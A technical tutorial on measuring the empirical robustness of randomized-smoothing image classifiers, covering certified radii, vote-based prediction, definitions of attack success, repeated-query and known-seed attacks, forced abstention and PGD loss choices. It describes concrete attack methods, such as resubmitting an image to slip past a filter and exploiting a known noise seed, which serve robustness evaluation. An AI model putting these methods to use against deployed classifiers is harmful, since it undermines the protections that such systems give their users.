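# How to measure the empirical robustness of randomized-smoothing classifiers

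## Randomized smoothing and what its evaluation estimates

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. A smoothed classifier adds different random noise to many copies of an input, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. An attacker can usually make an ordinary neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the search for one is called an attack. Stronger attacks have broken most proposed defences, but smoothing has a proven guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer of an idealised smoothed classifier, and gave a formula for that size. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees of the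 same kind.

Size here means the Euclidean length ‖δ‖ of the perturbation δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 steps of an ordinary image file, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

### The ideal classifier and the one that runs

Smoothing starts from an ordinary model f, the base classifier, which gives one class for each input. The designer chooses a noise level σ. The noise ε is then Gaussian, with an independent draw of standard deviation σ for every pixel value, which mathematicians write as ε ~ N(0, σ²I). The ideal smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over the whole noise distribution:

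g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

The noise level, σ, is the same for every input and sets a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues labelled 57% of unattacked images correctly at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. The σ = 1.0 classifier still had some guarantees against perturbations so large that the σ = 0.5 classifier had none.

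Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly when f is a neural network, so in practice people run a finite-vote classifier, which draws n noise samples, runs f on the n noisy copies of the image and counts the labels. Two calls on the same image draw different noise and can return different classes. The proofs are about the ideal g, a deterministic function that the finite-vote classifier only approximates.

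The vote probability p links the two. It is the chance that f gives the correct class on one noisy copy of a given input. With two classes, g is correct exactly when p is above 1/2. Each vote here is a whole label. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) distinguish this "hard" smoothed classifier from a "soft" one, which averages the network's class probabilities over noisy copies. They attack the soft version because it is easier to optimise against, and certify the hard one.

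### Why a small perturbation cannot change the ideal answer

For two classes the theorem is short. If f gives the correct class with probability p > 1/2 on noisy copies of x, then g returns that class at x + δ for every perturbation with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With more classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes.

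The argument looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known facts. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. All one knows about f is that it labels a share p of the original cloud correctly. To do the most damage after the move, f should place its errors where the moved cloud is dense compared with the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the densities depends only on the position along the direction of δ, and it grows steadily in that direction. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with everything beyond it wrong. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which finds the most powerful statistical test between two distributions.) That boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖, and the share of correct votes is

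Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the theorem.

The argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so it holds for a network of any size. R is also the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer beyond R. For a particular f, however, R can greatly underestimate how robust g is. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional case with σ = 1 in which f is wrong only on an interval around the input. If the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, f is correct on 54% of the noisy copies and the theorem gives R = 0.1. But moving the input in either direction puts fewer of the noisy copies in that interval and raises p, so no perturbation can change g's answer.

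### A linear example

The running example is a linear base classifier f with two classes, for which everything can be computed by hand. Let σ = 0.5, and let the image lie on the correct side, 1.0 from the boundary. A noisy copy gets the wrong label only when the noise moves it more than 1.0 towards the boundary, which is two standard deviations. So p = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977 and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which is the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every two-class linear classifier, the radius equals the true distance and g is the same as f.

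The best attack moves the image straight toward the boundary. An attack of size 0.9 leaves it 0.1 away, and p falls to Φ(0.2) ≈ 0.579. The ideal classifier is still correct, but only narrowly. The table shows what happens as the image crosses the boundary. Its last column gives the probability that a plain majority of 101 votes goes to the wrong class, calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

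| Attack size | Vote probability p | Ideal classifier g | Wrong majority among 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | correct | practically never |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | correct | practically never |
| 0.9 | 0.579 | correct | about 5% |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | tie | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.421 | wrong | about 95% |

### PREDICT: a vote with a test

A plain majority gives no warning when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues therefore add a statistical test. Their procedure PREDICT takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, a number of votes n and a permitted failure rate α, and runs as follows:

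1. Draw n noise samples, add each to x, run f on every noisy copy and count the labels.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that n_A is the number of heads in n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin.
4. If this p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no class.

The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the two classes were equally likely. With two classes, n = 100 and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. PREDICT is guaranteed to return a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. This guarantee covers agreement with g, not with the true label, so if g misclassifies an image, PREDICT will usually return the same wrong class.

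Comparing two classes is enough even when f chooses among a thousand and the data determine which two are compared. In *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, Hung and Fithian (2016) prove that a two-sided test between the leader and the runner-up is a valid test of whether the leader really leads the whole field. The test already accounts for choosing the leader after seeing the counts, and additional candidates require no further correction. Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes and Ted Cruz about 214. If the two had equal support, each of their 490 combined votes would be equally likely to go to either, and a lead this large has a two-sided p-value of 0.006.

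PREDICT returns a wrong class only if that class leads the vote and the test passes. Its guarantee follows because, given that a wrong class leads, the test passes with probability α. Cohen and colleagues write "exactly α" here, citing Hung and Fithian. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that this conditional claim can fail when counts can tie, as votes can, and gives a counterexample with three binomial counts. The guarantee still holds for two classes, because the wrong class would need 67 of 100 votes with a chance below 1/2 on each, which has a probability below 0.00044, less than half of α.

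PREDICT abstains less often when it uses more votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over the same range, because most of the abstentions at 100 votes were on images that g got wrong anyway.

Those rates are for clean images, and an attack can raise them considerably. In the linear example, the clean image gets about 98 of 100 votes and passes the test almost every time. After the attack of size 0.9, it gets about 58 on average and reaches the 67 needed to pass in only about 4% of calls. PREDICT abstains in nearly all the others, and a scorer may or may not count those abstentions against the classifier. With 1,000 votes, but the same attacked image and ideal classifier, the image passes in about 96% of calls.

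### CERTIFY: a class and a radius

Unlike PREDICT, the companion procedure CERTIFY gives a radius. It needs far more votes because it has to estimate p, not just identify the top class.

CERTIFY first classifies n₀ = 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common class as its guess. It then draws n = 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get the guessed class. From that count it computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of the class, which holds with confidence 1 − α. If the bound exceeds 1/2, CERTIFY returns the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. It does not estimate the runner-up's probability separately, because that probability can be at most one minus the guessed class's.

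The two samples are separate because a class may lead the first one partly by luck, and a confidence bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. A wrong guess usually leads only to an abstention, because a class that is not the true leader has a probability of at most 1/2, and its lower bound therefore exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α.

For the clean image in the linear example, 100,000 votes give a bound of about 0.976 and a radius of about 0.99, just short of the true 1.0. The shortfall is larger for images with p very near 1. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for α = 0.001, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, the share of images certified was 37% at radius 1.0, 29% at 1.5 and zero at 2.0. The share is zero at 2.0 because the number of votes limits the radius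 that can be certified, not because an attack succeeded there.

### A floor from proofs and a ceiling from attacks

The evaluation aims to estimate the true robust accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that g labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to r. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they bound this accuracy from below and above.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof, with stated confidence, rules out any change of answer within r. It is a lower bound because an image without a certificate may still be robust, as in the case with the bad interval. The definition has to include the correct label because, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class, even if the present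 class is wrong or someone has already tampered with the input. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class everywhere with a probability of 0.75, which earns a certificate at every point but is useless.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack of size up to r. It is an upper bound. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, while a failed one shows only that this search did not find any. For the ideal classifier, then,

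certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Both inequalities hold only up to sampling error. On the left, each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the raw share of certified images "approximate" certified accuracy, and give a formula that turns it into a proper lower bound. With 500 images, α = 0.001 and a raw figure of 49%, the formula subtracts about one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. On the right, the evaluator uses a finite vote to decide whether each attack succeeded. The attack of size 0.9 in the linear example fails against g, but a majority of 101 votes would record a success about one time in twenty. Enough of these errors can push the measured accuracy below the true robust accuracy, so that it is no longer an upper bound.

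A single reported robust accuracy combines errors from a weak attack, a finite number of votes and a finite test set, and each error has a different remedy.

A weak attack makes the reported robustness too high. Suppose the attacker in the linear example may use a perturbation of size 1.1, which is enough to cross the boundary, but picks its direction at random. In a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, a random step of that length typically moves the image only about 0.02 towards or away from the boundary. The vote probability hardly changes, so the image looks robust when it is not. Using more votes and more images makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. Cohen and colleagues' own published attack on smoothed classifiers was not very effective, which Salman and colleagues attribute to the quantity it maximised.

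Because the number of votes is finite, the verdict on a single image is random and can be wrong in either direction. Errors are most likely when p is near 1/2, and a good attack pushes p toward 1/2, including on many images where it fails to push p past it. Taking more votes on the same attacked image reduces this error.

Even with a perfect attack and unlimited votes, the estimate would have sampling error, because the test images are a sample of those the classifier might be given. Cohen and colleagues ran certification on 500 ImageNet images, which took 110 seconds per image. An accuracy of 49% on 500 images has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a two-point gap between classifiers tested on separate samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

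## What counts as breaking a classifier whose answers vary

An attack on a deterministic classifier either changes its answer or fails. A finite-vote classifier can get the same attacked image right on one call and wrong on the next. The evaluator therefore has to decide how often the classifier must go wrong, and over how many calls, before the attack counts as a success. An attack could succeed when:

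- the ideal classifier g changes from the correct class to another;
- one fresh answer, a majority over n new noisy copies, is wrong;
- a fresh answer is wrong with probability at least P, a level that the evaluator chooses;
- at least one of N repeated queries with the same image gets a wrong answer;
- the classifier abstains.

The certificate covers only the first definition, so that is the one to use when comparing an attack with a certificate. Averaging the second over a test set gives the accuracy a user would see on a single call. Requiring a probability P suits an attacker who needs the attack to work reliably, while counting any failure in N queries suits one who can keep trying without penalty. Abstentions matter to an attacker who only wants to make the classifier unusable.

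### One attack, five verdicts

In the linear example, the attack of size 0.9 leaves g correct, with p = 0.579.

With 100 votes, the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution with mean 57.9 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.579 × 0.421) ≈ 4.9. The correct class needs 51 votes for a majority, and the binomial probabilities from 51 to 100 add up to 93.3%. The wrong class leads in 4.5% of calls and the vote ties in 2.2%. Counting ties as failures, one fresh answer is wrong 6.7% of the time. (An odd number of votes avoids ties, which is why the figure for 101 votes was nearer 5%.)

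Ten calls with independent noise are all correct with probability 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

With α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class only if that class gets at least 67 of the 100 votes. This is because 67 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin have a two-sided p-value of about 0.0009, which is below α, while 66 heads have a p-value of 0.0018, which is above it. The correct class reaches 67 votes in only 4% of calls and the wrong class in fewer than one in a million, so PREDICT abstains in the remaining 96%.

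| Definition of success | Result at attack size 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Ideal classifier is wrong | No |
| One fresh answer from 100 votes is wrong | 7% of the time |
| A fresh answer is wrong with probability at least 0.8 | No, the probability is 0.07 |
| At least one of 10 answers is wrong | 50% of the time |
| PREDICT abstains (n = 100, α = 0.001) | 96% of the time |

An evaluator could honestly report this attack as a complete failure or as an almost certain success.

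Scoring each image on one random answer is also noisy. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found this with purification defences, which add noise to an image and then clean it up with a generative model before classifying it. Robustness estimates from a single purification run were highly unstable, even when the attack had averaged over 20 random runs at each step. The paper therefore reports robustness under a majority vote over 50 runs as well as for a single run. But these two figures describe different classifiers. If single runs classify an image correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 50 runs is correct about 90% of the time, so voting improves the classifier as well as making the measurement more stable.

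An attack that defines success too loosely can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The original code of AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, accepted a perturbed image as adversarial after a single wrong answer. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a corrected version that evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. The correction lowered the measured accuracy of purification defences by up to 10 percentage points. The original code had been stopping at images that the defence misclassified once by chance, many of which it classified correctly on a later call.

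### Requiring a wrong answer with probability P

*Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) calls a perturbed image adversarial at level P if a new answer has probability at least P of differing from the class g gives the original image. This definition uses g's class, not the true label, so it measures robust accuracy only on images that g originally classifies correctly.

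With two classes and an odd number of votes, P = 1/2 gives the same result as the ideal classifier. At a higher P, the attacker must go past the boundary of g by a distance that depends on the number of votes. For P = 0.8, a direct binomial calculation shows that the attacker needs, on average, 80% of individual votes to be wrong if the classifier uses one vote, about 55% if it uses 100 and 51% if it uses 1,000. In the linear example, these shares correspond to attack sizes of 1.42, 1.06 and 1.02. So a classifier with fewer votes is harder to fool reliably, although its boundary is the same and its wrong answers begin at smaller attack sizes.

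Testing this definition directly takes a lot of computation, because every complete answer needs n runs of the base classifier. Maho and colleagues instead counted an attack as successful at level P if at least nP (rounded up) of the n individual votes were wrong. At n = 100 and P = 0.8, this shortcut requires at least 80 wrong votes, which is much stricter than requiring an 80% chance of a wrong majority. At attack size 1.06, about 55% of the votes are wrong and the majority is wrong in 80% of calls, so the attack meets the definition, but it would almost never count as successful under the shortcut. An attacker would have to go to 1.42 to get 80 wrong votes even half the time, so the shortcut overstates the required distance by about a third.

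With very few votes, the shortcut can make the opposite error and accept an attack it should reject. If n = 1, one wrong vote satisfies the shortcut at any P, so the attack of size 0.9 would pass 42% of the time, even though the definition rejects it at P = 0.8.

A better shortcut, which also takes little compute, is to draw a large fresh sample of individual votes on the finished attack, estimate the share that are wrong, and use the binomial distribution to compute how often a majority of n votes would be wrong. With 10,000 votes, the standard error of the share is at most half a percentage point, which is usually small enough to tell whether the share is above or below 55%.

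### Why fewer votes looked more robust

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 200 random ImageNet images. They used three black-box attacks, HSJA, SurFree and RayS, which use only the class the classifier returns. Each attack used up to 2,000 queries to search for the smallest perturbation that changed the answer. The average perturbations were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. Raising P made little difference, and so did increasing the noise, which mainly reduced accuracy. The classifier looked more robust to all three attacks when it used fewer votes.

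The ideal classifier doesn't depend on n, so fewer votes can't have made g more robust. Maho and colleagues attribute the result to the randomness of the answers, which disrupts the attacks' search. All three attacks use a binary search to find the boundary between the original image and a misclassified one. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half that appears to contain the boundary. In the linear example, a test at attack size 0.5 gets a wrong answer 16% of the time with one vote, and almost never with 100. After a wrong answer, the search looks only at smaller sizes, even though the boundary is at 1.0.

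The effect was smaller for RayS, which uses binary search to reduce the perturbation but doesn't depend on it to make progress. HSJA depends on binary search much more, because it estimates the direction of the boundary from noisy copies of a point that should lie exactly on the boundary. Maho and colleagues note that HSJA sometimes crashed because the classifier gave all those copies the same answer.

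These results describe the protection against an attacker who uses these tools and has 2,000 queries. They are weaker evidence about the distance to the nearest harmful perturbation. A limit on queries also gives the attacker less information when the classifier uses fewer votes, because 2,000 answers summarise 200,000 labels from the base classifier at n = 100 but only 2,000 at n = 1. An attacker with a copy of the base classifier can avoid this limit by drawing their own noise and taking as many votes as they like. The claim that fewer votes suffice therefore needs a test with a white-box attack, which uses the model's internals.

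### Repeated queries

Some attackers need only one mistake, such as a person trying to get a forbidden image past a filter, who may be able to upload it repeatedly. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until they get it. If a classifier answers correctly with probability a on each call, and each call uses fresh noise, all N answers are correct with probability aᴺ. The paper writes this as pᴺ, where p refers to complete answers, not to the individual votes behind the vote probability.

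They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. For each test image, they ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the resulting labels and divided them into groups of n. Each group's most common label served as one answer, giving 1,000 answers per image at n = 100. From these they computed how accuracy would fall as an attacker resubmitted the same image. Accuracy fell below that of a version with fixed noise for every n they tried, including the usual 100. The attack required no optimisation or knowledge of the model.

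The exponent applies to each image's probability of being classified correctly, before averaging over the test set. Suppose the classifier always gets half the images right and gets the other half right on 80% of calls. Its accuracy on one call is 90%. The fraction of images it gets right on all ten calls is (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2 ≈ 55%. Raising the average accuracy to the tenth power gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, which is too low because repeated queries don't affect the images that are always right.

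More votes quickly reduce the effect of repeated queries where g is correct by a clear margin. At attack size 0.9 with 1,000 votes, a single call gives a wrong answer less than once in a million times, and ten queries add almost nothing. Even close to the boundary, as long as g is correct, each call to PREDICT returns a wrong class with probability at most α, so ten calls return at least one with probability at most 10α, or 1% at α = 0.001. A paper that reports a figure for repeated queries therefore has to state N, n and whether the classifier may abstain.

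### Fixed-seed smoothing

Lucas and colleagues address this by removing the randomness. Their fixed-seed smoothing resets the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction, so the classifier adds the same noise each time and always gives the same answer for an unchanged image.

Lucas and colleagues argue that aᴺ can never exceed the accuracy of the fixed-seed version. This is true on average over seeds, because a random seed gives the correct answer with probability a, which is at least aᴺ. But it can fail on individual images once the seed is fixed. With 100 votes and the attack of size 0.9, about 93% of seeds make the fixed-seed classifier right every time, and about 7% make it wrong every time. With one of the bad seeds, its accuracy on this image is zero, while a classifier with fresh noise still has a 50% chance of getting ten answers in a row right. The same noise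 affects the whole test set, so an unlucky seed can lower the accuracy on many images at once. Evaluators who report fixed-seed results should repeat them with several seeds.

The protection is also limited to attackers who resubmit exactly the same image. Changing the image slightly gives the base classifier different noisy copies, which may change the answer.

#### Does knowing the noise help the attacker?

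Lucas and colleagues then attacked the fixed-seed and fresh-noise versions with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that raise the model's loss and keeps the total change within a permitted size. The two versions' robust accuracy converged at about five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's measured robustness comes from combining answers from several points near the image rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

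The convergence may be partly due to a weak attack. Lucas and colleagues followed the PGD attack of Cohen and colleagues, who acknowledge that it maximises a different quantity from the one an attacker cares about. Two classifiers will look equally robust if the attack misses the weaknesses of both. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents a later attack that uses certified radii to guide its search, and this attack found considerably smaller adversarial perturbations against smoothed classifiers than PGD did. PGD therefore left room for improvement, though this doesn't show that a better attack would find a difference in robustness between the two versions.

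Lucas and colleagues' own results suggest that an attack can exploit a single known noise pattern, at least in another defence, the purification method DiffPure. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise but 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised the figure to 83%, and three were enough to match fresh noise against the attack they used.

In principle, the gap can be enormous even with many votes. In a constructed example with σ = 0.5 and n = 101, the base classifier is wrong whenever any of 51 chosen pixel values falls in one of a series of stripes, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.1 apart. On a random noisy copy, each value has about a 0.1% chance of landing in a stripe, so each vote has about a 0.95 probability of being correct wherever the attacker moves the image. The ideal classifier is therefore always correct, and the certified radius is 0.82.

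Now suppose the attacker knows the 101 stored noise samples. They can pair each of the 51 pixel values with a different noisy copy and shift that value by at most 0.05, so that the paired copy lands in a stripe. This makes 51 of the 101 votes wrong, a majority. The perturbation has length at most 0.05 × √51 ≈ 0.36, well within the certified radius. An attack that averages over fresh noise could never find this perturbation, because under fresh noise all perturbations of this image are equally ineffective.

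A known fixed seed voids the certificate because PREDICT and CERTIFY rely on noise that is independent of the input. An attacker who knows the noise can choose an input to suit it, so the binomial calculations no longer apply. The theorem about g remains true, but the fixed-seed classifier's answers no longer reliably match g's. Keeping the seed secret helps only while the attacker's image doesn't depend on the noise, and an attacker who adjusts the image after seeing earlier answers may gradually learn about the noise.

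Evaluators can still record a seed so that others can reproduce an evaluation. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) explain in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that two copies of an ordinary random number generator produce the same sequence if they start from the same seed. Seeding the generator only once, at the start, gives new noise on every call and still makes the whole evaluation repeatable. The generator must also be sound. Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 of a generator's output and made certification misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81, even though the altered generator passed a standard set of randomness tests.

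### Abstention as a success for the attacker

Cohen and colleagues point out that PREDICT is vulnerable even inside the certified radius. An attacker who pushes the vote probability down to just above 1/2 leaves g correct but makes PREDICT abstain on most calls. In the linear example with 100 votes, abstention is the most likely outcome for every attack size between about 0.79 and 1.21.

They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a margin over the others, but don't work it out. For two classes it follows from the formula for the worst base classifier. If PREDICT needs a vote probability of at least t to answer reliably, then it has that probability for every perturbation up to

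σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

If "reliably" means a correct answer in 95% of calls, at α = 0.001, then t is about 0.74 for 100 votes, 0.58 for 1,000 and 0.52 for 10,000. In the linear example, the corresponding radii are 0.68, 0.90 and 0.97, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary certificate. With 100 votes, an attacker can stop the service from answering reliably with about two thirds of the perturbation needed to change g's answer.

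Whether that matters depends on what happens after an abstention. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that pass an input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, when they can't certify the model's answer. If the system abstains on a share A of inputs, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + A × cost of the fallback.

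By one estimate, a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. At that ratio, raising the abstention rate from 12% to 96% multiplies the average time per input by about eight, and a team of reviewers sized for the lower rate could not keep up.

Lorenz and colleagues forced classifiers to abstain by planting a backdoor during training, which made certification fail whenever a small pattern appeared in the image. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The attacker had to interfere before deployment, and the certifiers tested compute strict bounds on a network's output rather than using randomized smoothing. Their experiments show that forced abstention is a practical threat, but they don't measure how easily a small perturbation of the kind Cohen and colleagues describe could make a smoothed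 image classifier abstain.

### Reporting correct, wrong and abstained answers

Counting abstentions as either correct or wrong answers can reverse a comparison, as Cohen and colleagues' results for clean ImageNet images at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 show. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Votes | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
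| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

Using 10,000 votes gives the highest share of correct answers but also the highest share of wrong ones. Using 100 votes gives fewer wrong answers and also does better when abstentions are left out of the total, but a classifier could do very well on that second measure by answering only the easiest images.

Reporting abstentions and wrong answers separately also helps to explain a low certified accuracy, because certified accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between them. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares ordinary Gaussian noise with noise adapted to network traffic. In one comparison, certified accuracy was 72 points higher with the adapted noise, mostly because the abstention rate was 60 points lower. On another dataset, certified accuracy was low partly because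 the smoothed classifier often gave the wrong class.

An attack might fail merely because the model refused to answer, which is an argument for not allowing abstentions in attack tests. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs, counts abstentions when it reports certificates but makes the classifier always return a label in its attack experiments. Forcing a label is reasonable for testing whether smoothing hides information, but for a deployed classifier that can abstain, it would measure a different system from the one in use.

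The safest practice is to report n, α and the percentages of the whole test set that are correct, wrong and abstained on after the attack. Empirical robust accuracy is the correct percentage alone, since an abstention is not a correct classification. Where a safe fallback exists, the wrong percentage matters most, and the abstained percentage shows how many inputs the fallback would have to handle. An evaluator who compares the results with a certificate also needs to judge whether the smoothed classifier g is itself wrong on each abstained input, because PREDICT can abstain within the certified radius without contradicting the proof.

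The three shares also depend on the attack's goal. If the attacker in the linear example may use perturbations up to size 1.5, the full 1.5 is best for causing wrong answers, since PREDICT with 100 votes then returns the wrong class almost every time. An attacker who wants abstentions should stop at 1.0, where the vote is evenly split and PREDICT abstains in 99.9% of calls. An attack that aims only for wrong answers goes past that point, so a low abstention rate after such an attack is weak evidence of how well the classifier would withstand an attempt to make it abstain.

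## How noise enters the attack

A white-box attacker draws their own noise samples, called the generation noise. They use these samples and the base classifier's internals to calculate which small change to the image is most likely to cause a misclassification. An attack that combines the samples badly can miss real weaknesses.

### Projected gradient descent over many noisy copies

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a loss, which is a number that grows as the model gets worse at recognising the correct class. The usual choice is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. To find a perturbation δ of size at most r, PGD starts at the original image and repeats three operations T times:

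1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move the image a fixed distance along it.
3. If δ is now longer than r, shrink it to length r.

Salman and colleagues use a step length of 2r/T, so the steps together could cover twice the permitted distance. For r = 1.0 and 20 steps, each step has length 0.1.

Against a smoothed classifier, a gradient computed on one noisy copy may point in a direction that harms only that copy. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages over many copies. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, credit the method to Athalye and colleagues, who proposed it for defences whose randomness makes gradients unreliable, and describe it as the standard treatment. With EOT, computing the gradient takes four operations:

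1. Draw m noise samples ε₁, …, εₘ.
2. Run the network on each noisy copy x + δ + εᵢ and record qᵢ, the probability it gives to the correct class.
3. Combine the m probabilities into one loss.
4. Differentiate that loss with respect to δ.

Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network for each of the m noise samples. An attack with 128 samples and 20 steps needs 2,560 forward and 2,560 backward passes per image.

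### Averaging the losses or averaging the predictions

There are two natural ways to combine the probabilities. The attacker can take the loss on each copy and average the losses:

average loss = (1/m) Σ (−log qᵢ).

Or they can average the probabilities first and take the loss of the result, which is the objective that Salman and colleagues call SmoothAdv:

SmoothAdv loss = −log((1/m) Σ qᵢ).

Salman and colleagues stress that the two formulas describe different attacks, although they look alike. Raising the average loss means searching for an image that still fools the base classifier when noise is added, whereas raising the SmoothAdv loss directly lowers the probability that the soft smoothed classifier gives to the correct class.

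With two classes, a network might give the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another, so it gets the first right and the second badly wrong. An attacker could then either lower the second probability to 0.001 or lower the first to 0.4.

| Change | Average loss | SmoothAdv loss | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36 | 0.79 | 1 of 2 |
| Second copy from 0.01 to 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |
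| First copy from 0.9 to 0.4 | 2.76 | 1.58 | 0 of 2 |

The change to the second copy raises the average loss more, but it flips no vote because the network already misclassifies that copy. SmoothAdv uses a loss that rises more with the change that flips a vote.

The gradients follow the same pattern. A two-class network turns a raw score z into the probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A small decrease in the score of copy i raises the average loss at the rate (1 − qᵢ)/m, which is 0.05 for the first copy and 0.495 for the second. It raises the SmoothAdv loss at the rate qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/Σqⱼ, which is 0.099 for the first copy and 0.011 for the second. The average loss therefore puts about ten times as much weight on the misclassified copy, while SmoothAdv puts about nine times as much on the correctly classified one.

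The average loss is a sensible training objective. Cohen and colleagues use it to train their base classifiers and justify this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average loss is at least as large as the loss of the averaged prediction. Minimizing the average loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. An attacker wants to increase the loss of the averaged prediction, and raising its upper bound doesn't necessarily do that. In the table, the change to the second copy adds 1.15 to the average loss but 0.01 to the SmoothAdv loss.

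With a single noise sample (m = 1), there is nothing to average, so both losses equal −log q₁ and have the same gradient. Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to perturb images during training, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of about 0.5 from 49% to 56%. They trained all their ImageNet models with m = 1, so the choice between the two losses can't explain that gain, which must come from training on images perturbed by an attack that includes noise.

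SmoothAdv attacks the soft classifier, which averages probabilities over noisy copies, rather than the vote itself. The two can disagree. With two classes, if three noisy copies have true-class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the average is 0.42 and the soft classifier is wrong, but the vote is two to one for the correct class. Salman and colleagues show that multiplying the network's raw scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities brings the soft classifier closer to the vote. This also makes the loss harder to optimise, and they leave open whether it would improve the attack. The evaluator should judge success by the vote, whatever the attacker optimises.

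### Why the gradient is biased

The SmoothAdv loss uses the average over all possible noise, but an attacker can only estimate that average from m samples. Although the sample average of the probabilities is unbiased, its logarithm is biased because the logarithm is nonlinear. The gradient estimate is therefore biased at any finite m, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge, but it converges to the true gradient as m grows.

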